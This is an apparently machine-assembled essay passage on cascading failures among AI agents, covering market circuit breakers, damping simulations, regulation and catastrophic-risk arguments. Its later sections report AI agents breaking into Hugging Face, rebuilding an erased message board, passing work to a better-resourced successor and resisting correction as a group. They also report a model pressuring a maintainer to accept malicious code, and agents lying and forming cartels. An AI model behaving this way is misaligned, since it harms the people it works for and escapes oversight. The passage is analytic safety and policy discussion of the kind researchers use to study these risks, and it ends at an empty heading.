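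The call has four priorities: realistic and reproducible test beds, including virtual marketplaces and work involving several organizations; the science of how networks of agents fail; the systems that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments; and ways to monitor and control agents already in use. FRAIL, which tested models from September 2026, addresses parts of the first three, but it doesn't mix agents from different developers. The funders are especially interested in agents with different owners.

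According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, grants can be up to $1 million each, so the money would cover about ten projects of that size. Applicants must explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem they want to study. A company has a clear reason to test how its own agents work together, but much less reason to pay for testing them among competitors' agents, which it may not be able to access.

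## Circuit breakers and other ways to damp a cascade

Operators who learn from a simulation that their population of agents can collapse still need a way to interrupt the collapse. Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically halt or slow activity once it crosses a limit. A five-second pause in trading probably helped end the flash crash of 2010, but later halts in the United States and China had worse side effects.

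### Nearly 1,300 halts in one day

After the flash crash, American exchanges adopted price bands for individual securities. In 2015 the band for a large company's shares usually extended 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and was twice as wide just after the market opened. If the price stayed at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading paused for at least five minutes.

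On August 24, 2015, share prices fell sharply as the market opened. Exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to the New York Stock Exchange report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). Of these, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of assets and trade like a single share.

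Arbitrage firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. That morning, some of the holdings had no current price because exchanges had halted trading in them or not yet opened it. Firms could not trade those shares to offset their risk, and some firms' systems flagged the unusual prices as data errors and shut down. The halts protected people trading the halted shares but made every fund that held those shares harder to price.

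One fund of large, supposedly stable companies fell as much as 46%, while the index it tracked fell about 4%. *The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, a critical letter to the SEC, lists 11 halts in this fund in an hour, several of them about 15 seconds after trading had resumed. The price bands also slowed recoveries, and over 60% of the day's halts stopped prices that were rising. After the bands narrowed at 9:45, a price that had fallen 10% needed more than two 5% steps to recover, because it had to rise 11%.

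Missing prices were only part of the problem. Wilson and colleagues note that QQQ, a fund of Nasdaq shares, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, although all those shares had opened on time at 9:30. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the fund halts to a jump in trading and a shortage of waiting orders. The halts therefore probably worsened a disruption that had already begun.

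A separate breaker is designed to stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%. It did not trigger, even though the largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%. According to an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the official index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on their main exchange, so it fell only 5.2%.

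Exchanges later agreed that the exchange listing a security should manage its reopening. *Joint Industry Plan Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (Federal Register, 2017) describes the aim as reducing repeated halts.

### Four days of China's circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% fall in the main index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The first halt came at about 1:13 p.m. that day, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before the index reached the second limit. A Hong Kong sales trader quoted in *China's Seven-Minute Selling Frenzy Shows Circuit-Breaker Risks* (Treacy, 2016) said they had "rushed to the door". The market closed within minutes of reopening.

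The market fell 7% and closed early again on January 7, and the regulator suspended the rule. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator's spokesman said the breaker had done more harm than good but was not the main cause of the slump.

This rush to trade before a halt is called the magnet effect. Suppose an investor expects to lose 2% if a closure traps them overnight, or 0.5% by selling in a hurry now. Selling makes sense once the chance of a closure exceeds 25%, and each hurried sale raises that chance for everyone else, so the limit itself creates a feedback loop.

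On October 27, 1997, United States stock markets stopped trading for 30 minutes after a 4.5% fall. Prices fell again after the restart, and 24 minutes later they reached a second limit that closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by American exchanges and trading firms, says that setting the two limits so close together and the threat of closure may have added to the selling. The limits are now 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last closes the market for the day.

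### Whether the magnet effect is real

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which prices swing more and trading jumps as the market nears a circuit breaker's limit, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's market data support these predictions. It also finds that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk, which a halt prevents, or to speculate irrationally.

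Studies have reached different conclusions about whether a limit on an individual price draws the price toward it. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites evidence of this "magnet effect" among shares in Taiwan and South Korea, but a study of Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to turn back.

The American market hit its 7% limit four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On each of those days the index fell further after the halt but did not reach the 13% limit. On another day it fell 6.07% before rising again. The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at either limit. WFE, a trade body for exchanges, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts.

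These findings are weaker than they seem. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, which left hardly any time for a rush. The March 18 halt is the best test because prices had been falling for about two hours. Shortly before it, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was similar to January's for most types of security, which counts against a magnet effect. However, the exchanges and trading firms that assessed the halts were judging their own rules.

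The halts seem to have done some good. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

I think the outcomes in the two countries differed mostly because of what would happen at the next limit. In the United States, the next limit after a 7% halt was six percentage points away, and reaching it meant another 15-minute wait. In China, the second limit was two points below the first, and reaching it meant that nobody could sell until the next day. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, also point to the dominance of individual investors there.

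### Other ways to damp a cascade

A halt adds time but leaves agents ready to react the same way when it ends. Other methods change those reactions or the links between agents.

Rate limits and fees lower the loop gain. For example, a rule that cuts every response by a fifth lowers a gain of 0.95 to 0.76, so a disturbance grows to about four times its original size instead of 20 times. Exponential backoff has a similar effect on retries. But limits and fees also hold back the buyers or repair programs that would end the disturbance, and a small fee will not deter someone who fears a large loss.

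Random delays spread out simultaneous actions. If 10,000 agents retry in the same second, they overwhelm a server that can handle 200 requests per second. If each agent waits a random time of up to 100 seconds, about 100 requests arrive per second, which the server can handle. But the average agent waits 50 seconds, and the delays don't reduce the total amount of work, so they don't help if the server cannot handle that total.

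Batch auctions remove the reward for being slightly faster. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fill them together at one price. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for how this helps a slower trader. If an interval lasts L, the slower trader arrives d later, and ties are random, the slower trader wins with probability

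½ × (L − d) / L.

In continuous trading, the slower trader would always lose. If orders are instead collected and executed together at fixed intervals, a trader who is 1 millisecond slower has a 25% chance of winning when the interval is 2 milliseconds and a 49.5% chance when it is 100 milliseconds. At the longer interval, an extra millisecond of speed is worth very little.

Batch auctions make everyone wait, including people in a hurry, and leave traders less certain that their orders will go through, according to *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026). They have grown in Europe alongside ordinary trading, but *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) says major exchanges have not adopted them as a replacement. The American exchange IEX instead delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Batch auctions would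 not stop a large seller from using up the available buyers. They would limit a trading cascade to one round per auction, but with ten auctions a second, the cascade would still move too fast for people to react.

Quarantine cuts the links along which a fault spreads. If an affected agent reaches ten others and each has a 20% chance of catching the fault, the reproduction number is 2. Isolating the agent after three contacts lowers it to 0.6. But quarantine also blocks useful messages, such as the ones agents have used to persuade infected peers to remove a self-copying prompt.

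### A test of damping in automated wealth management

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compares several of these methods in a simulated stock market where AI agents manage clients' money. Each agent forms a view of 20 American shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models.

Kohli based the market's underlying price changes on 8,312 days of real returns from 1990 to 2022. One company supplies the model for 80.5% of agents, its measured share of chatbot use in September 2026. Agents with models from different suppliers partly agree in their views, and Kohli took the level of agreement from the study by Ross and colleagues described earlier. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market.

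Half of the agents sell shares when prices become more volatile than a target. If volatility reaches twice the target, such an agent sells half of its shares. Also, 30% of agents halve their holdings after a 15% loss. Each rule protects the client, but the sales push prices down, which can trigger more sales.

Kohli found that the extreme losses caused by agents grew with their share of the market. When agents managed 1% of the market, the five-day fall they caused exceeded 0.62% in only 1% of five-day periods. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Overall volatility barely changed, so a regulator watching only volatility would probably miss the danger.

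Kohli then changed one feature at a time, keeping the clients and underlying price changes the same:

| Change | Effect on extreme losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers | +0.2% (no clear effect) |
| Much more personalized views | +6% |
| Large random errors added to views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Trades spread over ten days | −36% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
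| Cap on agents' trading once it becomes heavy | −27% to −59% |
| Five-day trades, different settings and a medium cap | −63% |

Diversifying views did little because most views are about which shares are better than others. An agent that prefers one company to another sells the second to buy the first, so the index hardly moves even if a million agents agree. The risk rules make agents sell everything at once, but giving agents different settings for those rules makes them sell at different times and in different amounts. This gives buyers time to arrive, and some sales never happen because conditions improve first.

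The best method depended on the rule that caused the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, giving agents different settings reduced extreme losses by 65%, and slowing their trading reduced them by 19%. When every agent sold after losses, slower trading reduced extreme losses by 34%, while different settings had no clear effect. The tightest trading cap was in force on more than half of all days, which is a heavy restriction for an emergency measure. When the methods were combined, the medium cap was needed on only 0.7% of days.

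Kohli also replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. The combination reduced the added fall to 2.5 points, although this second figure is very uncertain.

The combination cut extreme losses by 59–70% under 14 other sets of assumptions, so the result does not depend on one choice of numbers. It does depend on what the agents have views about, because a language model that told every client to sell all their shares would move the whole index. When Kohli gave all the agents false bad news, the index fell about 1.2% whatever the mix of suppliers. When the false news reached only one supplier's agents, the index fell 1.05% if that supplier served 80% of all agents and 0.19% if it served 10%. A diverse mix of suppliers therefore still protects against one supplier's mistake. Kohli's model leaves out traders who might profit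 by buying during the fall, or by selling ahead of the agents and making it worse.

### Pausing agents that have no exchange

An exchange can halt trading because every trade on it passes through its computers. AI agents owned by different companies have no such common point. A model supplier could cut off every agent using its model, but this would also stop agents that had nothing to do with the problem and miss agents running on other models. A company can pause its own agents. The owner of a website or database can refuse requests from agents, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but the agents may then go elsewhere.

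These parties would need to agree in advance on what triggers a pause and how to announce it. Even established exchanges can be slow to coordinate a pause. In March 2020, CME, which runs the E-mini market, learned of each stock market halt on a conference call and stopped its own trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps, and a swarm of agents could take far more actions in a minute.

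A single company may not be able to see that agents everywhere are acting together. Kohli proposes that each platform add up its clients' trades and combine the totals using a method that reveals only the overall sum, with random noise added to protect privacy. In simulations with 10 million clients, a trading cap based on this sum worked as well as one based on exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days. The same approach could count retries or requests to a shared service. It would need current data; old prices kept the American breaker from triggering in 2015.

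Stopping an agent instantly can also do damage. An agent moving a customer's savings might have withdrawn the money from one bank but not yet deposited it in another. A safe pause would let the agent finish or reverse that transfer, then prevent it from starting another. The agent should also cancel its scheduled jobs, release any shared files it has locked and record what it has done, so that it does not repeat a payment after the restart. Exchanges allow something similar when they let traders cancel orders during a halt. Agents that depend on a paused agent's output must be told that the output is out of date, or they could face the same problem as the firms pricing funds in 2015.

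Restarting all the agents at once can cause a second failure. Suppose 1,000 agents each produce one request per second and a server can handle 1,200. If requests pile up during a 15-minute pause, 900,000 are waiting at the end. With all the agents running again, the server can handle only 200 old requests per second and needs 75 minutes to clear them. If half the agents restart first, it needs about 21 minutes. Discarding requests that no longer matter would shorten the recovery further. If agents resend requests while they wait, the queue may never clear, as happened with Amazon's leases.

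A restart should therefore depend on the state of the system as well as the time elapsed. After 2015, Wilson and colleagues recommended extending halts until buy and sell orders were closer to balance, because reopening too early led to another halt. After a market-wide halt, American stock futures now reopen five minutes before shares, which gives traders a price to work from. Operators of AI agents could similarly restart a small group first and check that the original fault has gone.

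Restarting also needs practice. American stock exchanges rehearse market-wide halts four times a year, and the MWCB Working Group recommended that the most important trading firms all take part at least once a year. Even so, firms were unsure how different exchanges would handle orders after the first halt of March 2020, but later restarts went more smoothly.

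## Regulating the system as well as its members

Circuit breakers act once a cascade has begun. Regulators can also try to make cascades less likely, and the 2008 financial crisis convinced many of them that checking banks one at a time was not enough. Macroprudential regulation is aimed at the stability of a whole system, as opposed to the soundness of each member.

Suppose every bank has $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of capital, and must keep capital of at least 5% of assets. Asset prices fall by 1%, which leaves each bank with $99 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital, or about 4%. A bank can get back to 5% by selling $19 billion of assets and repaying debt. This works if only one bank does it. But if they all sell and prices fall another 2%, each bank loses $1.6 billion on the $80 billion it still holds. Its capital is then about 3.1% of its assets, lower than the 4% it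 had before selling.

A supervisor looking at one bank would have approved of the sale. A macroprudential regulator might require banks to hold capital equal to 7% of their assets in good years and allow 5% in bad ones. The same 1% fall in prices would then leave each bank with about 6.1%, and none would need to sell.

### What financial authorities have done about AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them. In November 2024 it named four main ways AI could threaten financial stability: dependence on a few suppliers, traders who act alike, cyberattacks, and poor models or data. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks and lacked comparable data.

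In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned about trading models that profit from turmoil. It was also concerned that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. It chose to improve its monitoring and did not propose new rules. One of its sources is a survey of firms. In the 2024 edition, 75% of firms used AI, and the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those named.

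FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft from June, offers financial firms a "menu" of 12 voluntary practices, such as assigning responsibility for AI, testing it, and managing dependence on outside suppliers. GFMA (2026), a trade body, welcomed the practices. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), from the British conduct regulator, similarly gives firms examples of good and poor practice.

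The FSB reasons that responsible adoption by each firm reduces the risk to the whole system. That is often true, but the example of the banks shows that it isn't always. A hundred firms could each follow all 12 practices, choose the same excellent model, and be exposed to the same flaw.

In the final version, published in October 2026, the FSB recommends that firms specify clearly when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

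Human approval is hard to scale. If 10,000 agents each asked for approval once an hour and each request took two minutes, a firm would need more than 330 people on duty at all times. Officials at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May that keeping someone accountable overall matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

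Some of the FSB's recent work looks at the whole system. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), published in August, Andrew Bailey warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets and of risks from the most advanced AI. According to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, he asked financial firms and technology suppliers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms at once, or a technology they share. In November the FSB made AI a priority for 2027 and warned about the debt funding AI investment, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports. The debt warning is macroprudential, but it concerns who loses money if AI disappoints, not how agents behave together.

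None of these steps limits how many firms can rely on one model, or requires anyone to test different firms' agents together.

### What lowers the loss from a shared model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses mathematical models to compare ways of protecting a large population of agents. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own.

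Segmentation, which divides agents into groups that cannot reach one another, works well against contagion. In a large random network, an outbreak with a reproduction number R above 1 can reach a share S of the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−RS).

If R is 2, S is about 80%. With ten isolated groups, an outbreak that starts in one of them reaches at most 8% of all agents. An attacker who starts outbreaks in five groups could still reach 40%.

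Segmentation does not help when the fault is in a model that every group uses. Suppose each agent loses $1 a year on average from ordinary mistakes, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update costs every agent another $100. The expected loss is $2 per agent. In a large population, the average loss over the worst 5% of years is

100 × 0.01 / 0.05 + 1 = $21 per agent.

If the same faults struck agents independently, they would average out and the figure would be close to $2. Neither adding more agents that use the model nor dividing them into groups lowers the $21, because the update reaches every group.

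Nagaraj and Lee find two remedies. One is prevention, such as removing an agent's ability to make large, irreversible payments. The other is to reduce the share of agents exposed to the fault. If half were not exposed, the $21 would fall to $11. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong.

This assumes that agents which leave the shared model face no similar risk from whatever they use instead. If half of them moved to a second model with its own 1% chance of an unrelated fault, each failure would do half as much damage, but failures would be about twice as common. The average loss over the worst 5% of years would still be $21, while the average over the worst 1% would fall from $101 to about $52. A second supplier therefore protects against a total failure more than it reduces overall losses, and it helps less if the two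 models tend to fail together.

Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that monitoring cannot reduce irreversible harm. This follows from their assumption that monitoring acts only after the harm is done. A check that stops a payment before it goes out would count as prevention.

When agents can message one another, a compromised agent can persuade others as well as infect them through shared software. If each compromised agent affects an average of 0.8 others through software and 0.4 through persuasion, neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they give a reproduction number of 1.2, which is enough to sustain one. Firms would need to restrict which agents can message each other, as well as which systems are connected.

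Agents could create a common risk even without sharing a model. Suppose each agent follows its peers, so its losses rise by a fraction λ of their average loss. This multiplies everyone's losses by 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when markets are under stress, the multiplier doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 for all agents. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that λ rises under stress, but no experiment has tested this. All their numbers are illustrative, so the monograph can help match safeguards to dangers but doesn't estimate how large the dangers are.

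Regulators would also need to know what the agents have in common, because in the simulation of automated wealth management, similar risk rules did more damage than a shared model.

### Proposals beyond finance

Economists have long proposed taxing activities that harm others. In Pigou's example of the two roads, a toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time would produce the planner's split. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI agents. They worry that general intelligence could first emerge from a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They propose that agents trade in controlled markets whose rules discourage collective harm.

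Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so they propose a fee that rises with how much a contribution repeats what is already there. They also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents. At a hundredth of a cent per request, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's job-queue experiment would have cost $240, while an agent that backed off and sent 17 would have paid less than a fifth of a cent. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such taxes have drawbacks. The taxes would also apply to useful messages, such as warnings.

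Each agent, including those created by other agents, would have an identifier that nobody can forge, listed in a central register and tied to a legally verified owner. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The overseer could be fooled, so it would need protection and testing. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further with a map of rules that sets out who can act, what others can observe, and which actions bring penalties.

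Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents. They also propose insurance priced by risk, taxes on dangerous accumulations of computing power, and shared databases of incidents, open only to approved overseers. Incident reports could reveal a pattern that no single company would notice, especially if companies also reported near misses.

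A concentration limit would cap the share of a market's agents that run on any one model. Nagaraj and Lee suggest tracking concentration with a Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' shares. The index is 0.68 if two suppliers have 80% and 20% of the market, and 0.10 if ten suppliers have equal shares. But it only measures suppliers' shares, so a regulator would also need to measure how often different suppliers' models fail together.

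Regulators could also run stress tests across many companies. The Bank of England did this in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers and funds. Each firm said how it would respond to a market shock, then answered again after learning the effects of the others' actions. Some funds were counting on loans that banks were unwilling to make, which no firm could have discovered by testing itself. Regulators could test AI agents in a similar way by giving several companies' agents the same false report and letting them react to one another.

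Who can apply such controls depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. One organization may govern all the agents, as when an insurer runs its own claims system. Several organizations may put their agents into a marketplace with agreed rules. Or agents may meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

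A single organization has less control over agents in a marketplace than over its own, and less still over agents on the open internet. An insurer can switch off its own agents but not a customer's, and in a marketplace the operator may have to act. On the open internet, companies depend on shared infrastructure and collective action. OpenAI's agents moved from a setting OpenAI controlled to the open internet when they attacked Hugging Face, which could lock them out but not shut them down. Reid and colleagues identify failures that no existing organization is in a position to prevent, but they deliberately make no policy recommendations.

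### What current law covers

The European Union's AI Act applies the term "systemic risk" to individual models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions chain reactions that could affect a whole city, and under a voluntary code of practice, developers should consider whether their models might collude or clash with other AI systems. But each developer considers only its own model, and the Act makes nobody responsible for monitoring a population of agents from many developers.

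The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it has caused, such as a death or damage to critical infrastructure. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, would probably not have qualified.

Some financial rules cover interactions. European exchanges must require firms to test their algorithms, and must be able to halt trading and identify which algorithm produced an order. The last requirement amounts to a register of trading agents, and exchanges can meet it because every order passes through them. European financial authorities can also oversee technology suppliers that many firms depend on, though mainly to keep the suppliers' services secure and running.

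Outside such markets, ordinary law still applies. Competition authorities can pursue price fixing, and a company whose agents break into another's computers may face a lawsuit. But these laws address wrongdoing, and a cascade can occur even if nobody has done anything wrong.

### Objections to system-wide rules

No supervisor can see the whole system. Financial authorities have inspectors and decades of reporting rules, yet they still lack good data on which firms use which models. Other industries have less oversight to build on, and agents can cross borders in seconds. Regulators could begin with services that many agents use, such as marketplaces, payment systems and the largest model suppliers, but they would miss agents that deal with one another directly.

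Diversity can also reduce quality, as it did in the simulated job markets. Suppose a concentration limit costs 100 firms an average of $1 million a year each because some must use a worse model, and it halves the damage from a shared failure that would otherwise cost $10 billion. The limit pays for itself only if the chance of such a failure is at least 2% a year, and nobody knows whether it is.

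Rules can make agents behave alike. If a regulator told every firm to stop its agents and ask for approval after a 5% loss, they could all stop buying at the same moment, much as firms did in 2010 when they paused to check their data. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring each firm to set its own limit, since varied settings helped in the wealth-management simulation.

The evidence of harm is also thin. Most of it comes from simulations, and the financial authorities mostly describe what could happen. This is a good reason to start with inexpensive measures that produce evidence, such as incident reports, registers and joint stress tests. Thin evidence is a weaker argument for doing nothing, because a system can seem stable until a large enough shock arrives.

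### Banning large swarms

Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, goes much further in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026). He argues that large swarms "should be outlawed" because people can keep track of only a small group, perhaps fewer than ten agents. He points to the attack on Hugging Face and several other break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

A ban would be simpler than most of the other proposals, and it could have prevented the Hugging Face attack if it had covered all the agents in the test. But OpenAI meant those agents to work separately, so a rule that applied only to agents meant to work together would not have covered them. A ban would also have stopped the team of 1,000 agents that produced the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Davenport gives no evidence for a limit of about ten agents, and three were enough for the sabotage in Anthropic's coding experiment.

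A limit on each company's swarm would also not solve the macroprudential problem. If 1,000 companies ran nine agents each, all would obey the limit, but the 9,000 agents could still use the same model and react to the same news. The trading programs in the flash crash belonged to many separate firms, so breaking up large swarms would not have stopped them from interacting.

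## How much these failures add to catastrophic risk from AI

How far regulators should go depends partly on how much harm a cascade could do. Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes irreversible global harm, such as the death of much of humanity or a permanent loss of human control. The flash crash, the cloud outages and the agent swarms of 2026 all did far less harm than that.

Interaction among agents could raise catastrophic risk in three ways. It could cause a catastrophe by itself, even if every agent did what its owner wanted. If one agent were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend, interaction could spread its bad behavior to thousands of others. Interaction could also weaken the institutions people would need to respond to some other danger.

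### Catastrophe with obedient agents

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks competition alone could lead to catastrophe. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, eventually forming a "production web" that no longer needs human workers. People get plenty of cheap goods, so courts and regulators struggle to show any harm. By the time everyone realizes that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the companies are too well defended to stop. They gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

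Critch tells several versions of the story, including one in which companies automate managers first and another in which they automate engineers first. All end the same way because competition favors whoever automates fastest. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter which agents carry out each step. Shutting down one company would not stop it, so he wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve each agent's goals.

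He also describes a "flash war", in which two countries build systems that detect attacks and retaliate automatically. If each system raised a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 years would be

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

Requiring a person to order nuclear retaliation would not help if the system gave that person false information. A nuclear strike also cannot be reversed the way exchanges reversed the most extreme trades of the flash crash.

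The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano objected that the companies in the production web are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they stop serving their own shareholders. A later reviewer of Critch's post agreed with them and called the post a distraction from bigger problems. Critch replied that a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it because consultation was slow, while wishing that other boards would not do the same. Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when an AI keeps a board happy while drifting away from what the board wants. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call the problem.

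The rest is about how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose careful companies reinvest 95% of their income, ruthless ones reinvest 99%, and both earn the same returns. By the time the ruthless companies have grown 10,000-fold, the careful ones have grown

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900-fold,

so they have lost only about 31% of their relative size. Christiano expects the cost to be small in this way. But if waiting for human approval halved the careful companies' growth rate, they would grow only 100-fold and end up a hundredth of their former relative size. Critch's story needs a handicap closer to the second case. It also needs companies to adopt the most efficient methods quickly, and another reviewer pointed out that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist.

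Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, raise a similar worry about competition. In their example, 90 of 100 fishing boats turn back to protect whales while the other ten return with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. But they also expect safer agents to make the whole population safer, so they argue for governing the interactions between agents as well as aligning each one.

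### Losing influence gradually

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, people lose their leverage. These losses can reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can use their wealth to press for laws that favor them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be permanent.

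A feedback loop lasting years or decades would leave far more time to respond than a market crash does. But no single day's change would be large enough to trip a circuit breaker, and the people who gain from each step would have reason to oppose reversing it.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, manipulation, insecure computer systems, lost trust and economic disruption weaken society until it collapses under a further shock that it would once have survived. A server that has lost its spare capacity is similarly vulnerable to surges.

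Swarms of AI agents could help weaken a country's ability to handle an emergency. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that swarms can fabricate the appearance of public agreement. If people follow an apparent majority, a government could struggle to win support for emergency limits on AI even if most people privately favored them. The mechanism is plausible, because both people and language models follow visible majorities in experiments. It is much harder to test how much this would weaken a country's response to a real emergency.

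### Anderson's four lessons

Anderson makes the most detailed case that groups amplify misalignment, drawing on three incidents. The first is the attack on Hugging Face. In the second, during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In the third, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents.

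The espionage case illustrates Anderson's first lesson, that a group of safe agents may not be safe. Each agent saw only a fragment of the operation, so neither the agents' refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped it. Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction from people can still resist it as a group.

The second lesson concerns "sudden turns", in which many agents start to misbehave together. Safety researchers have often worried about an AI that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. Anderson argues that an AI that misbehaves only in certain situations can also be dangerous if many copies enter the same situation. This could happen if agents pass bad ideas to each other, or if they all read the same harmful material in a company's shared code.

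Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each misbehaves on one day in 1,000. If they do so independently, about ten misbehave on a typical day, and staff can learn from those cases. If a shared trigger sets them all off on the same day, the average is still ten a day, but staff see nothing for 999 days and then face all 10,000. Evidence that a model has no consistent hidden goal would not rule out such a trigger. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family, which are less likely to respond to the same trigger. Anderson considers these failures less dangerous than deliberate plotting but thinks AI companies underestimate them.

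The third lesson is that swarms will tend to become more ambitious than their members. Agents with ambitious goals are more likely to need help, so they have more reason to recruit others. Within a swarm, they also have more reason to spread their goals. Shutdowns then remove the swarms that are easiest to find and leave the more persistent ones. Anderson says the core of this argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on indirect takeover risk from swarms. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that an ambitious goal might only need to arise in one copy of a model, which could pass it to others through shared memory.

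The Hugging Face attack gives this argument mixed support. Agents sought one another out after getting stuck, and they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI erased it. The swarm could also outlast its members. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with more computing power as its own budget ran low. But the swarm kept to its modest aim of passing a test and did not show the growth in ambition that Anderson predicts. Clark expects more capable agents to find more ways to communicate, which could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals together.

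Anderson's fourth lesson is that fixing one problem can worsen another. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator made them more willing to defer to the group. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to do business tasks, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds in a simulated business contest. This behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

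### Reasons to expect a small contribution

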